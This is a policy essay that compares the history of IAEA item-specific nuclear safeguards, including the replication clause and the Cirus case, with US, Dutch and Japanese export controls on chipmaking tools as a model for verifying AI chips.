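# From item-specific to comprehensive nuclear safeguards as a model for AI chip verification

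## What nuclear safeguards check and how AI chips are made

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons. In the 1960s, inspectors checked reactors and fuel that a state had bought on condition of peaceful use, but generally not plants it had built itself. Most states have since accepted checks on all their nuclear material, and many now also let inspectors look for unreported nuclear activities.

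No treaty covers the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and they have no such system, though researchers have published proposals for one. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. Like the first safeguards, these restrictions apply only to goods that cross a border. The question in both fields is what happens to the check when a state makes the goods itself, as China is trying to do with lithography tools, the machines that print circuits on silicon.

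### Fissile material and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can split when hit by neutrons of any energy, even slow ones. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as examples. Neither can be used as found in nature. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. Plutonium occurs only in traces.

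A state can therefore obtain weapons material by enriching uranium or by producing and separating plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. From 20% upwards, the product counts as high enriched uranium, which the IAEA treats as directly usable in a weapon. Plutonium is made in a reactor, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. It leaves the reactor mixed with highly radioactive waste and is separated by reprocessing. Enrichment and reprocessing also have civilian uses, since power reactors commonly burn uranium enriched to a few per cent and some burn recycled plutonium, so an enrichment plant alone does not show what its owner wants it for.

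The IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The agency also estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to make metal weapon components from plutonium metal, or one to three months from spent reactor fuel.

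The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It does not ban enrichment or reprocessing. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but each has voluntarily offered some civilian material or plants from which the IAEA may choose what to safeguard. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty (Fischer, 2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*).

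China and the United States, the two states any agreement on AI chips would most need, are both in the exempt class. The NPT has never required either to accept the safeguards at home that it requires of Germany and Japan.

In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

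### Diversion, undeclared activity and the two tests of a declaration

Safeguards start from a declaration: the state reports what it has and where. Things can then go wrong in two quite different ways.

Diversion means removing declared material from its permitted use. Iran is a current example. The IAEA estimates that before the recent conflict with the United States and Israel, the country held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. In June 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, wanted returning inspectors to check first whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any of it was missing. Inspectors know what material should be there and compare it with what they find.

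An undeclared activity is one that the state had to report but did not. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three sites that Iran had never declared, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at all three. Seals and inventory checks could not have led inspectors to these sites, because there was no inventory for them.

Some cases involve undeclared activity at a known site. For example, a state might put unreported uranium targets into a reactor that inspectors visit regularly, irradiate them and take the plutonium away. The IAEA calls this misuse, and it separates the search for undeclared production at declared sites from the search for undeclared activity in the country as a whole.

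The same difference gives two tests of a declaration. A declaration is correct if what the state reported is true, and complete if the state reported everything it had to. Suppose a state declares 200 fuel assemblies in one store. Inspectors count 200 and measure a sample to rule out dummies, which gives them good evidence that the declaration is correct. If the state keeps 50 more in a warehouse it never mentioned, the declaration is still correct but incomplete.

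Verifying completeness, meaning that a state has declared all its nuclear material, is much harder than verifying the material it has declared. Inspectors can finish counting declared material, but a search for material that may not exist has no definite end, and the IAEA itself speaks of "credible" rather than absolute assurance. The agency reports the two findings separately each year. For 2024, Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists 137 states that had accepted both comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol, the 1997 agreement that widens inspectors' access. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. The unfinished evaluations don't imply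 wrongdoing by the 61 states, but they show how long a finding of completeness can take even with the widest access available.

The system reached this point in three stages, and the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors approved a model document for each. INFCIRC stands for "information circular", the series in which the agency publishes such documents.

| Period | Stage | Model document and date of approval | What the checks cover |
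|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–68 | Item-specific safeguards | INFCIRC/26 (January 1961, extended 1964); INFCIRC/66 (1965, extended 1966 and 1968) | Listed materials, equipment and facilities |
| 1971 | Comprehensive safeguards | INFCIRC/153 (April 1971) | All nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities |
| 1997 | Additional Protocol | INFCIRC/540 (May 1997) | Wider declarations and access, on top of an existing agreement |

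Aparo (2022), writing in *IAEA safeguards* as head of the agency's safeguards department, says the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in Iraq in the early 1990s prompted the move from the second row to the third. Iraq had comprehensive safeguards in force at the time. Item-specific agreements still apply in the few states that never accepted comprehensive ones, and many states have not taken the last step, the Additional Protocol. At the end of June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with a safeguards agreement in force, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol.

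### From lithography tool to data centre

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, in a factory called a fab. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how the wafer moves between dozens of different machines through hundreds of steps that add and remove material to build up layers of transistors and wiring. The machines account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab.

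Lithography tools set the pattern for each layer of a chip by projecting light onto a coating on the wafer. Older tools use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newest, which make the finest patterns, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost up to nearly $400 million each. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV tools. It sold 300 new lithography systems in 2025, including the older kinds, down from 380 the year before. That is few enough for an inspectorate to list by serial number, though the tools are useless without etching, deposition and measuring machines, which other firms make.

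Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but do not own fabs. They hand their designs to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to order, and for AI chips that nearly always means TSMC of Taiwan. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. Those shares cover chips of every sort, including cheap ones on old production lines. At the advanced end TSMC's lead is wider still. It has the vast majority of capacity in the 3-nanometre class, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from a research group that tracks AI hardware. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology, and a smaller number is newer.)

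TSMC's rivals Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre products to market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those products were processors for laptops and phones, so they have done little so far to reduce TSMC's dominance in AI chips. IAPS expects China's domestic output of AI chips in 2026 to reach only 1–2% of US companies' output.

Manufacturers cut each finished wafer, which holds many copies of the same circuit, into separate pieces called dies. The logic die, which does the calculating, needs very fast memory beside it to work at full speed. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this by stacking memory dies on top of one another. Three firms make almost all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

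The order among the three is not settled. The investment bank Bernstein has since estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in third-quarter HBM revenue, $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). No Chinese firm appears in Counterpoint's HBM figures, but China's CXMT grew from 4% to 10% of the wider memory market in one year.

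Packaging then joins the parts. In TSMC's method, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the logic die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries signals between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in AI chip supply from late 2024 to early 2025.

These later steps also distinguish AI chips from other chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Most advanced wafers go into phones, computers and other products. Monitoring memory and packaging would therefore reveal much more about the number of AI chips than counting advanced wafers alone.

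The supply chain is concentrated until the finished chips go into servers and the servers into data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on Epoch AI's work for a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and owners it could not name. The chips were harder to locate. Epoch searched only for large and visible data centres, and those it identified housed 15% of the total.

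### Why an agreement might count chips

Training the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of these chips working together for months. Most proposals for an international agreement focus on chips because they are physical objects made in a few factories, while software is easy to copy and hide. A typical proposal sets a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible and requires every collection of chips above it to be open to monitoring.

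*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into three tasks that closely match those of nuclear safeguards, although it covers how states use chips, not how they make them. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, that known data centres do no unreported work, and that nobody runs a hidden data centre. The nuclear counterparts are checking for diversion, misuse and undeclared activity, respectively.

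Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the fab to a monitored data centre, the search for hidden chips would be needed only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could leak out afterwards. They consider this feasible today because a fab that makes frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to keep secret. Of the eight proposals they compare, six include tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections, and two include export controls on fab equipment.

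That order of priorities makes sense while ASML is the only source of EUV tools and a handful of fabs do all the advanced work, because information about those few firms covers nearly the whole supply. But it depends on the industry staying this concentrated. A state with its own toolmakers could equip fabs that appear in no foreign company's sales records, and inspectors who started counting at the finished chip would then have no independent way to check whether they had found every fab.

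## Safeguards attached to supplied nuclear items

The IAEA's first safeguards applied to individual items, such as a reactor, a load of fuel or a stock of heavy water (water rich in a heavier form of hydrogen, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium). States accepted them mostly because suppliers would not sell without them. During the 1960s the agency set rules for material that passed through these items. Plants that buyers built by copying supplied items were a harder problem, and suppliers did not write rules for them until the mid-1970s.

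### The rules of 1961 to 1968

The IAEA's first safeguards system, set out in *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961, INFCIRC/26), covered only reactors with a heat output of less than 100 megawatts, the nuclear material in them and small research laboratories. It excluded mines and ore-processing plants. It also covered only the first generation of produced material. Plutonium from a safeguarded reactor came under safeguards, but if the state used that plutonium as fuel in a reactor of its own, any new plutonium it produced there was exempt.

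The Board of Governors then widened the system one type of plant at a time.

| Document | Board approval | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26 | January 1961 | Reactors below 100 megawatts (thermal), small research facilities |
| INFCIRC/26/Add.1 | February 1964 | Reactors of 100 megawatts and above |
| INFCIRC/66 | September 1965 | A rewritten system with general rules for all main types of plant and detailed ones for reactors |
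| INFCIRC/66/Rev.1 | 1966 | Reprocessing plants |
| INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 | June 1968 | Conversion plants, which change the chemical form of nuclear material, and fuel fabrication plants |

The IAEA's consolidated text, *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), does not limit safeguards to one generation of produced material, so they continue however many times a state uses that material to make more. The text allows safeguards on enrichment plants but has no special procedures for them. A safeguards treaty signed in 1976 still referred to such procedures as ones the Board might approve later.

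The rules in these documents bind a state only if it has an agreement with the IAEA that includes them, and without an agreement the agency has no right to inspect. This left much to negotiation. While the Board was drafting the first system, the United Kingdom objected that the text left too many questions to be decided case by case, according to *Agency Safeguards Against Diversion*.

### How safeguards pass from an item to its products

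Paragraph 15 of INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 lists three situations in which IAEA safeguards can apply. The IAEA may itself supply an item under a "project agreement". States that trade an item, such as the buyer and seller of a reactor, may jointly ask the agency to check it. A state may also volunteer one of its own nuclear activities for safeguards.

Paragraph 19 extends safeguards from those items to related nuclear material. Safeguards on a reactor also cover any material that it produces, processes or uses, whatever the material's origin. Safeguards on a batch of uranium also cover any material produced in it or with it, wherever that happens. Plutonium made from safeguarded imported uranium is therefore covered even if the state built the reactor alone.

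The agency tracks all this in an inventory. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) divides the inventory into three parts. The main part lists the supplied items and the material produced with them. The subsidiary part lists other facilities for as long as they contain safeguarded material, and the inactive part lists material that is exempt from safeguards or for which safeguards are suspended. A domestically built reprocessing plant is therefore listed in the subsidiary part when safeguarded fuel arrives and is removed when the last of that material leaves. Inspectors then have no right to enter the plant until more safeguarded material arrives.

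A plant may process safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel together. If the operator cannot keep the two apart, the whole batch comes under safeguards during processing. The state and the agency then agree which part of the output stays under safeguards.

The number of inspections depends on the quantity of material, which the agency measures in "effective kilograms". One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram, and so are ten tonnes of natural uranium. For a reactor, the agency uses the largest of three figures: the inventory, the annual throughput, and the most plutonium or other special fissionable material the reactor could make in a year. At 8 effective kilograms, equivalent to one significant quantity of plutonium, inspectors may make at most two routine visits a year. Above 60, they may visit at any time. At reprocessing plants, where plutonium appears in separated form, they may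 visit at any time if annual throughput exceeds 5 effective kilograms.

Inspectors looked for diversion at each plant and drew their conclusions plant by plant. Bytchkov and Carlson call this the "facility-level concept" in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*.

### Exemptions, substitution and release

A state can ask the agency to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards. The limits in paragraph 21 include 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium and 1 kg of "special fissionable material", which means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Plutonium counts towards the kilogram in full. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, and uranium below 20% as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. A state could therefore have 125 kg of uranium enriched to 4% exempted,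 since 125 × 5 × 0.04² = 1.

Paragraph 22 exempts the output of very small reactors, meaning those that make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, or that run below 3 megawatts, up to a national total of 6 megawatts.

Paragraph 23 concerns a reactor that is not under safeguards itself but burns some safeguarded fuel. If that fuel holds less than 30% of the fissile atoms in the reactor, safeguards cover only the same share of the plutonium the reactor produces. For example, if the reactor produces 10 kg of plutonium, safeguards cover 2 kg when the safeguarded share is 20% and all 10 kg when it is 30% or more.

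Paragraph 26(d) also allows a state to remove a batch of material from safeguards by substituting another batch of the same element, provided the replacement has at least as much fissile material in a similar or higher concentration. Two 8 kg lots of plutonium of the same quality are equally useful to a bomb-maker, so the agency loses nothing in the exchange, even though inspectors may end up guarding plutonium that has no connection with any import.

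Safeguards on supplied nuclear material end when the state returns it to its supplier, transfers it to another country under acceptable safeguards, uses it up or dilutes it beyond practical recovery. Uranium that was under safeguards only because it had been inside a safeguarded reactor is also released from safeguards once it has left the reactor and the operator has separated out the plutonium.

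### Agreements that expire

Paragraph 26(f) left a much larger loophole. Safeguards ended when the conditions in the agreement ceased to apply, "by expiration of the agreement or otherwise". Under INFCIRC/26, agreements to police a trade between states were supposed to run for a specified period. But a reactor can operate for decades, and plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A state with a fixed-term agreement could comply with every inspection until the agreement expired, then keep the reactor and all its plutonium free of any checks. INFCIRC/66 described continued safeguards on produced material as "desirable" but did not require agreements to provide for them.

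The Board dealt with the problem in 1973, on the basis of a memorandum from the Director General, GOV/1621, which Varadarajan (2008) reproduces in full in *Gov/1621*. The memorandum recommended that an agreement on supplied items last as long as the recipient actually uses them, and that the duties in the agreement continue for supplied nuclear material, and for plutonium or enriched uranium made with supplied items, until the agency releases that material under its normal rules.

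Terminating an agreement of this kind only stops new imports from being added to the inventory. Items already on the inventory remain there until the state has consumed them, returned them or transferred them under safeguards, or until they are no longer usable for nuclear purposes. The plutonium produced in a reactor stays on the inventory even after the reactor wears out and is removed from it.

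The Board's decision applied only to agreements made after it, and only to supplied items and what they produced. It did not expand inspection of plants that states built for themselves.

### An imported reactor and its copy

Suppose a state outside the NPT imports a heavy-water reactor in 1975 under an agreement that follows GOV/1621. The state mines its own uranium, makes its own fuel and has built a reprocessing plant. The reactor produces 10 kg of plutonium a year. After running it for a decade, the state's engineers build a second reactor to the same design, with domestic parts, fuel and heavy water.

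| Item | Under safeguards? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mine and ore mill | No | The rules exclude them |
| Domestic fuel plant | No | It handles only the state's own unused uranium |
| Domestic uranium inside the imported reactor | Yes | A safeguarded reactor is using it |
| Plutonium from the imported reactor | Yes | A safeguarded reactor produced it |
| Domestic reprocessing plant | Only while it holds that fuel or plutonium | The material carries safeguards in with it |
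| Uranium left over after reprocessing | No longer | It was covered only through its time in the reactor |
| Copied reactor, its fuel and its plutonium | No | Nobody supplied them or submitted them to safeguards |

The state now makes 20 kg of plutonium a year, but inspectors can account for only 10 kg. They may find the imported reactor's records in order every year, and the state has broken no rule. Its declaration is correct and complete because it never had to declare the second reactor.

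Safeguards would apply to a home-built copy of the reactor if the state had to import something for it. If the state imported uranium, some or all of the plutonium produced would be safeguarded, depending on the 30% rule. Imported heavy water would also bring the plutonium under safeguards if the supply agreement followed GOV/1621, which covers material made in connection with supplied non-nuclear goods. A heavy water supplier therefore kept some control over home-built reactors until the buyer could make its own heavy water.

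The IAEA's Statute allows safeguards on "information", including know-how, as well as on materials and equipment, and paragraph 15 also mentions information. But the list in paragraph 19 does not include material from a plant that a state built with supplied information.

### India's Cirus reactor and the 1974 test

India already had an imported reactor that was not subject to inspection. According to the archive entry *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada agreed on 28 April 1956 to provide a research reactor of its NRX type, to be used for peaceful purposes only. The United States supplied the heavy water, also for peaceful purposes. The reactor, later called Cirus, ran near Bombay from 1960 to 2010.

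The IAEA had no safeguards when Canada sold India the Cirus reactor, and the reactor did not come under them later, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The suppliers had little beyond India's promise of peaceful use. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, describes the safeguards in the Canadian agreement as minimal. India insisted that it was free to use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including nuclear explosions. In 1970 the United States told India that it did not consider explosives made with Cirus plutonium a peaceful use, but India rejected that interpretation.

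In May 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from Cirus. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion but, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), has since acknowledged that it was testing a weapon design. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) describes India as the first country to explode a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes.

We can learn little from Cirus about how well IAEA inspectors detect diversion, because they did not inspect the reactor. If an INFCIRC/66 agreement had covered it, all its plutonium would have gone on the inventory, regardless of who supplied the fuel (accounts differ on who did). Inspectors would then have had a fair chance of noticing that some was missing. But they could not have settled the argument about peaceful explosions, because INFCIRC/66 agreements barred uses that would "further any military purpose",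 and India maintained that its explosion had no such purpose.

The IAEA's Director General rejected that argument in February 1975, nine months after the test. He told the Board that the undertaking already ruled out using safeguarded items for any kind of nuclear explosive. Many later agreements include this ban explicitly.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but it could not take back what Indian engineers had learned. Canada had also given India designs for CANDU power reactors, which use natural uranium and heavy water. Many of India's later reactors follow those designs, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Under INFCIRC/66, a reactor that India built to a Canadian design with Indian materials had the same status as the copied reactor in the example above.

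### The replication clause

The Indian test prompted the main nuclear exporters to negotiate common conditions of sale. In January 1978, fifteen governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France, West Germany and Canada, notified the IAEA of the resulting guidelines, which it published in *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978), or INFCIRC/254. Each government announced that it would follow the guidelines as its own policy instead of signing a treaty. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland added that they still lacked the laws to carry out the technology rules in full.

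The guidelines have a "trigger list" of goods that suppliers should sell only under IAEA safeguards, with the duration and coverage that GOV/1621 recommends. Paragraph 6 adds the replication clause, which applies when a supplier transfers a plant for reprocessing, enrichment or heavy-water production, a major critical component of one, or the technology to build one. The recipient must accept IAEA safeguards on any plant "of the same type" that it builds during an agreed period. It must also keep a safeguards agreement in force at all times, so that the agency can inspect any other plant that turns out to use the transferred technology.

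An annex defines plants as "the same type" if they use the same physical or chemical process. If a supplier transfers a gas centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, every other centrifuge plant in the recipient state counts as the same type. If it transfers a reprocessing plant that uses solvent extraction, in which liquid chemicals draw plutonium and uranium out of dissolved fuel, every other solvent-extraction plant in the state counts as the same type.

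The agreed period lasts at least 20 years from the day the transferred plant first operates, or the day the recipient first operates a plant of the same type built after receiving the technology. There is a "conclusive presumption", which the recipient cannot rebut with evidence, that any plant starting up within the period uses transferred technology. Once safeguards apply to a plant, they continue after the period ends.

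Reactors are on the trigger list but not in the replication clause. The second reactor in the example would therefore have fallen outside the 1978 rules as well, and so would a power reactor that India built from a Canadian design.

In June 1975 West Germany and Brazil agreed to cooperate on almost the whole nuclear industry, from uranium prospecting to reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. The United States had asked about extra controls. West Germany replied in a note, summarised in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, that the only control it planned for plutonium beyond IAEA safeguards was a German veto on re-export. It also gave the interests of its nuclear industry as a reason not to delay the deal any longer.

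The safeguards treaty that followed in February 1976, which the United Nations (1976) printed in its treaty series, nevertheless dealt with copying in detail:

1. When one state first passes on technology in a listed field, it sends the IAEA a description. The fields include enrichment and reprocessing, and also the manufacture of reactors.
2. For 20 years after that notice, any plant that the recipient designs, builds or operates with "essentially the same" physical or chemical process counts as based on the transferred technology.
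3. The recipient reports each such plant to the IAEA, which adds it to the inventory.
4. If the supplier believes that the recipient has left one out, it must raise the matter promptly. If the two governments disagree, they must inform the agency, and a dispute can go to binding arbitration.

The safeguards requirement for plants that actually use transferred technology has no time limit. If Brazil had built such a plant after the treaty lapsed, the treaty would have come back into force immediately.

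The two periods can cover different plants. If West Germany described its enrichment process to the IAEA in 1976 and the first plant in Brazil started up in 1986, the treaty's presumption would cover plants that Brazil designed, built or operated up to 1996. Under the 1978 guidelines, it would cover any plant that started up before 2006, and possibly later ones.

### When the recipient designs its own plant

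It is very hard to prove that one plant is a copy of another. Engineers trained on an imported plant keep what they learned, and no inspector can tell which ideas in a new design came from which source. Under the presumption, inspectors need to establish only what process the new plant uses, which they can do from design information and a visit.

For about 20 years, therefore, a recipient cannot avoid safeguards by showing that it designed a plant independently. If Brazilian engineers had worked out a plant from published science alone, it would still have counted as a German copy under the treaty, as long as the process was essentially the same. A recipient could fairly object that one purchase had put its own inventions under inspection. Suppliers make the rule this broad deliberately, because a narrower one would fail whenever the recipient denied copying.

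Recipients could avoid the rule more easily by using a different process. The West German deal covered jet-nozzle enrichment, which separates uranium isotopes by forcing gas along a curved wall. The 1978 annex treats jet-nozzle and centrifuge plants as different types. Brazil's navy developed centrifuges outside safeguards in the 1980s, and the presumption in the 1976 treaty did not cover them. To bring them under safeguards, West Germany would have had to show that they drew on its technology.

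The same burden returns for new plants once the presumption expires. Under the 1978 guidelines, a supplier may still identify a plant as using its technology, but only "in consultation with the recipient", which by then has a strong incentive to disagree. The clause also doesn't help anyone find a plant, because it only gives inspectors a right to enter facilities that they or the supplier already know about.

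In letters that accompanied the guidelines, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Poland and the Soviet Union argued instead that suppliers should export only to states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Nobody would then need to determine where a design had come from. The other suppliers did not make this a common rule in 1978. Brazil eventually accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, along with mutual inspections with Argentina, and in October 1998 a protocol suspended the safeguards under Brazil's treaty with West Germany.

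### Pakistan and the states that remain

The Board approved a second treaty of this type on the same day in February 1976. France had agreed to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan, and the two countries' safeguards treaty with the IAEA, also in the United Nations series, included a replication clause. For a period that the two governments were to agree on, any other reprocessing plant in Pakistan that used solvent extraction would count as a copy of the French one. Since solvent extraction is the standard method, the clause covered almost any reprocessing plant Pakistan was likely to build. France could itself report a suspected copy to the IAEA after consulting Pakistan.

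The clause was never tested as intended. France backed out of the project in 1978, and Pakistan instead enriched uranium for its bomb in centrifuges based on designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. No government had sold Pakistan that technology, so there was no supply agreement that could have included a replication clause. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

The IAEA now works under item-specific agreements only in India, Israel and Pakistan. *Past, Current Status and the Future of Safeguards Implementation under INFCIRC/66/Rev.2* (2023), by IAEA officials Eltayb and Tsvetkov, reports that the number of facilities and the amount of material under these agreements are rising and require substantially more inspection work. India's more recent safeguards agreement refers to GOV/1621 for its termination terms, as Varadarajan points out, so this 1973 decision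 still governs how long those safeguards last.

For 2024 the IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in the three states had remained in peaceful use. All three have nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, are widely believed to have them, but the conclusion covers only the listed items. According to the IAEA study of 1989, Israel's list then consisted of a 5-megawatt research reactor and a quantity of American heavy water. Safeguards did not cover Israel's 26-megawatt heavy-water reactor in the Negev desert, which was fuelled with natural uranium, or a pilot plant there that extracted uranium from phosphates.

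## Export conditions on chipmaking tools as item-specific safeguards

Reactor exporters in the 1970s required inspections as a condition of sale. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan instead refuse to sell China their most advanced chipmaking tools, and they have few ways to check how Chinese buyers use the tools they can still get.

### The US, Dutch and Japanese rules

The Dutch government has kept EUV tools out of China since 2019. In January 2023 it reportedly agreed with Washington and Tokyo to restrict some DUV tools as well. The three governments have not published the details of the deal, and each then wrote its own rules. The Netherlands limited some DUV exports in 2023 but widened its controls only in September 2024. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, estimate that Chinese firms had two years to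 stockpile equipment before the restrictions tightened.

Much of what they bought was immersion DUV equipment, which puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. An immersion tool prints features of the 28-nanometre class in one exposure. A fab can also use it to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times (multi-patterning), though slowly and with many defects. According to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), the rules deny the most advanced immersion tools to all of China, but deny less advanced ones only to particular organisations.

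The US Commerce Department names those organisations on its Entity List, and exporters need a licence to supply them. It also restricts tools by end use, so a fab making advanced chips faces tighter rules than one making older types. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the Netherlands and Japan had adopted neither approach as of October 2024. Dutch and Japanese firms could therefore still supply some advanced equipment to a fab on the American list.

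The table sets these rules beside an INFCIRC/66 agreement with the longer duration that the IAEA adopted in 1973.

| | INFCIRC/66 agreement | Current tool controls |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Supply of an item under an agreement, or a state's own offer | Export of a tool above a technical limit, or to a listed company or restricted use |
| End-use promise | The recipient government promises the IAEA that it will not use the item for any military purpose | The buyer declares what it will make |
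| Inspection right | IAEA inspectors visit under the agreement, more often where there is more material | US officials need Chinese permission for each visit |
| Reach to products | All nuclear material produced in or with the item, through every generation | Some foreign goods made with US technology or content |
| Duration | As long as the recipient uses the item, and longer for the material it produces | As long as the exporting government keeps the rule |

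The trigger for nuclear safeguards has a firm physical basis, since a laboratory can measure whether a sample contains plutonium. A tool control has to set a performance threshold, and a small change in that threshold can exempt a whole factory. Patel and colleagues describe how this happened with CXMT, the Chinese memory maker. The original US rules of 2022 covered its most advanced process. In 2023 the Commerce Department changed how it calculated the relevant dimension, and the same process was no longer covered.

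Export conditions also depended on where the supplier made the tool. In 2024 the American firm Lam Research could not ship a certain etching chamber from its US factories to an advanced Chinese fab, but it could legally sell the same chamber from its plant in Malaysia, as long as no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

Fedasiuk and Torres propose to control lithography tools by measurable properties, such as wavelength, aperture and how accurately one layer lines up with the next. Officials would no longer have to rely on what buyers say they will make. This would give the trigger for controls a firmer basis, but it would not show where a tool went after delivery.

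### The foreign direct product rule

The closest American counterpart to the INFCIRC/66 rule on produced material is the foreign direct product rule. It lets the Commerce Department regulate items made abroad that are the "direct product" of US technology or software. A Dutch lithography tool might qualify because critical subsystems, including light sources from ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer, are under US jurisdiction.

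A companion rule, as Patel and colleagues described it in 2024, applied Entity List and end-use restrictions to foreign tools with more than 25% US-origin content. A tool with 24% escaped the rule entirely, whereas the 30% rule for safeguarded reactor fuel still covers a proportionate share of the plutonium below its threshold. Patel and colleagues considered lowering the US threshold to zero, which would let Washington block Dutch and Japanese sales on its own authority but would seriously damage diplomatic relations.

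INFCIRC/66 applies to a state's plutonium because that state signed an agreement, whereas the US rule applies to Dutch and Japanese companies without their governments' consent, which those governments resent. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing advanced tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

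The product rule also has no standing international inspection. No agency keeps an inventory of the tools and chips it covers, and no inspector has a right to track them. Companies are supposed to know their customers, and governments investigate when something looks wrong.

TSMC's dealings with Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, show how this can fail. The United States had banned supplies to Huawei since 2020, but in October 2024 researchers found that TSMC had made a key die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. According to a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC had produced nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, which ordered them as its own product and diverted them to Huawei. The existing system depended on outsiders noticing a die in a finished product, whereas an inspectorate that tracked dies from TSMC to their buyers would have had a shipment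 to reconcile long before the researchers' discovery.

### What end-use checks and service visits reveal

US officials sometimes visit Chinese fabs to check whether a tool is where the buyer said it would be. According to a letter from members of Congress that the House committee quotes, the visits need advance permission from the Chinese authorities and can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the officials. An operator with that much notice could move a tool back to its declared site.

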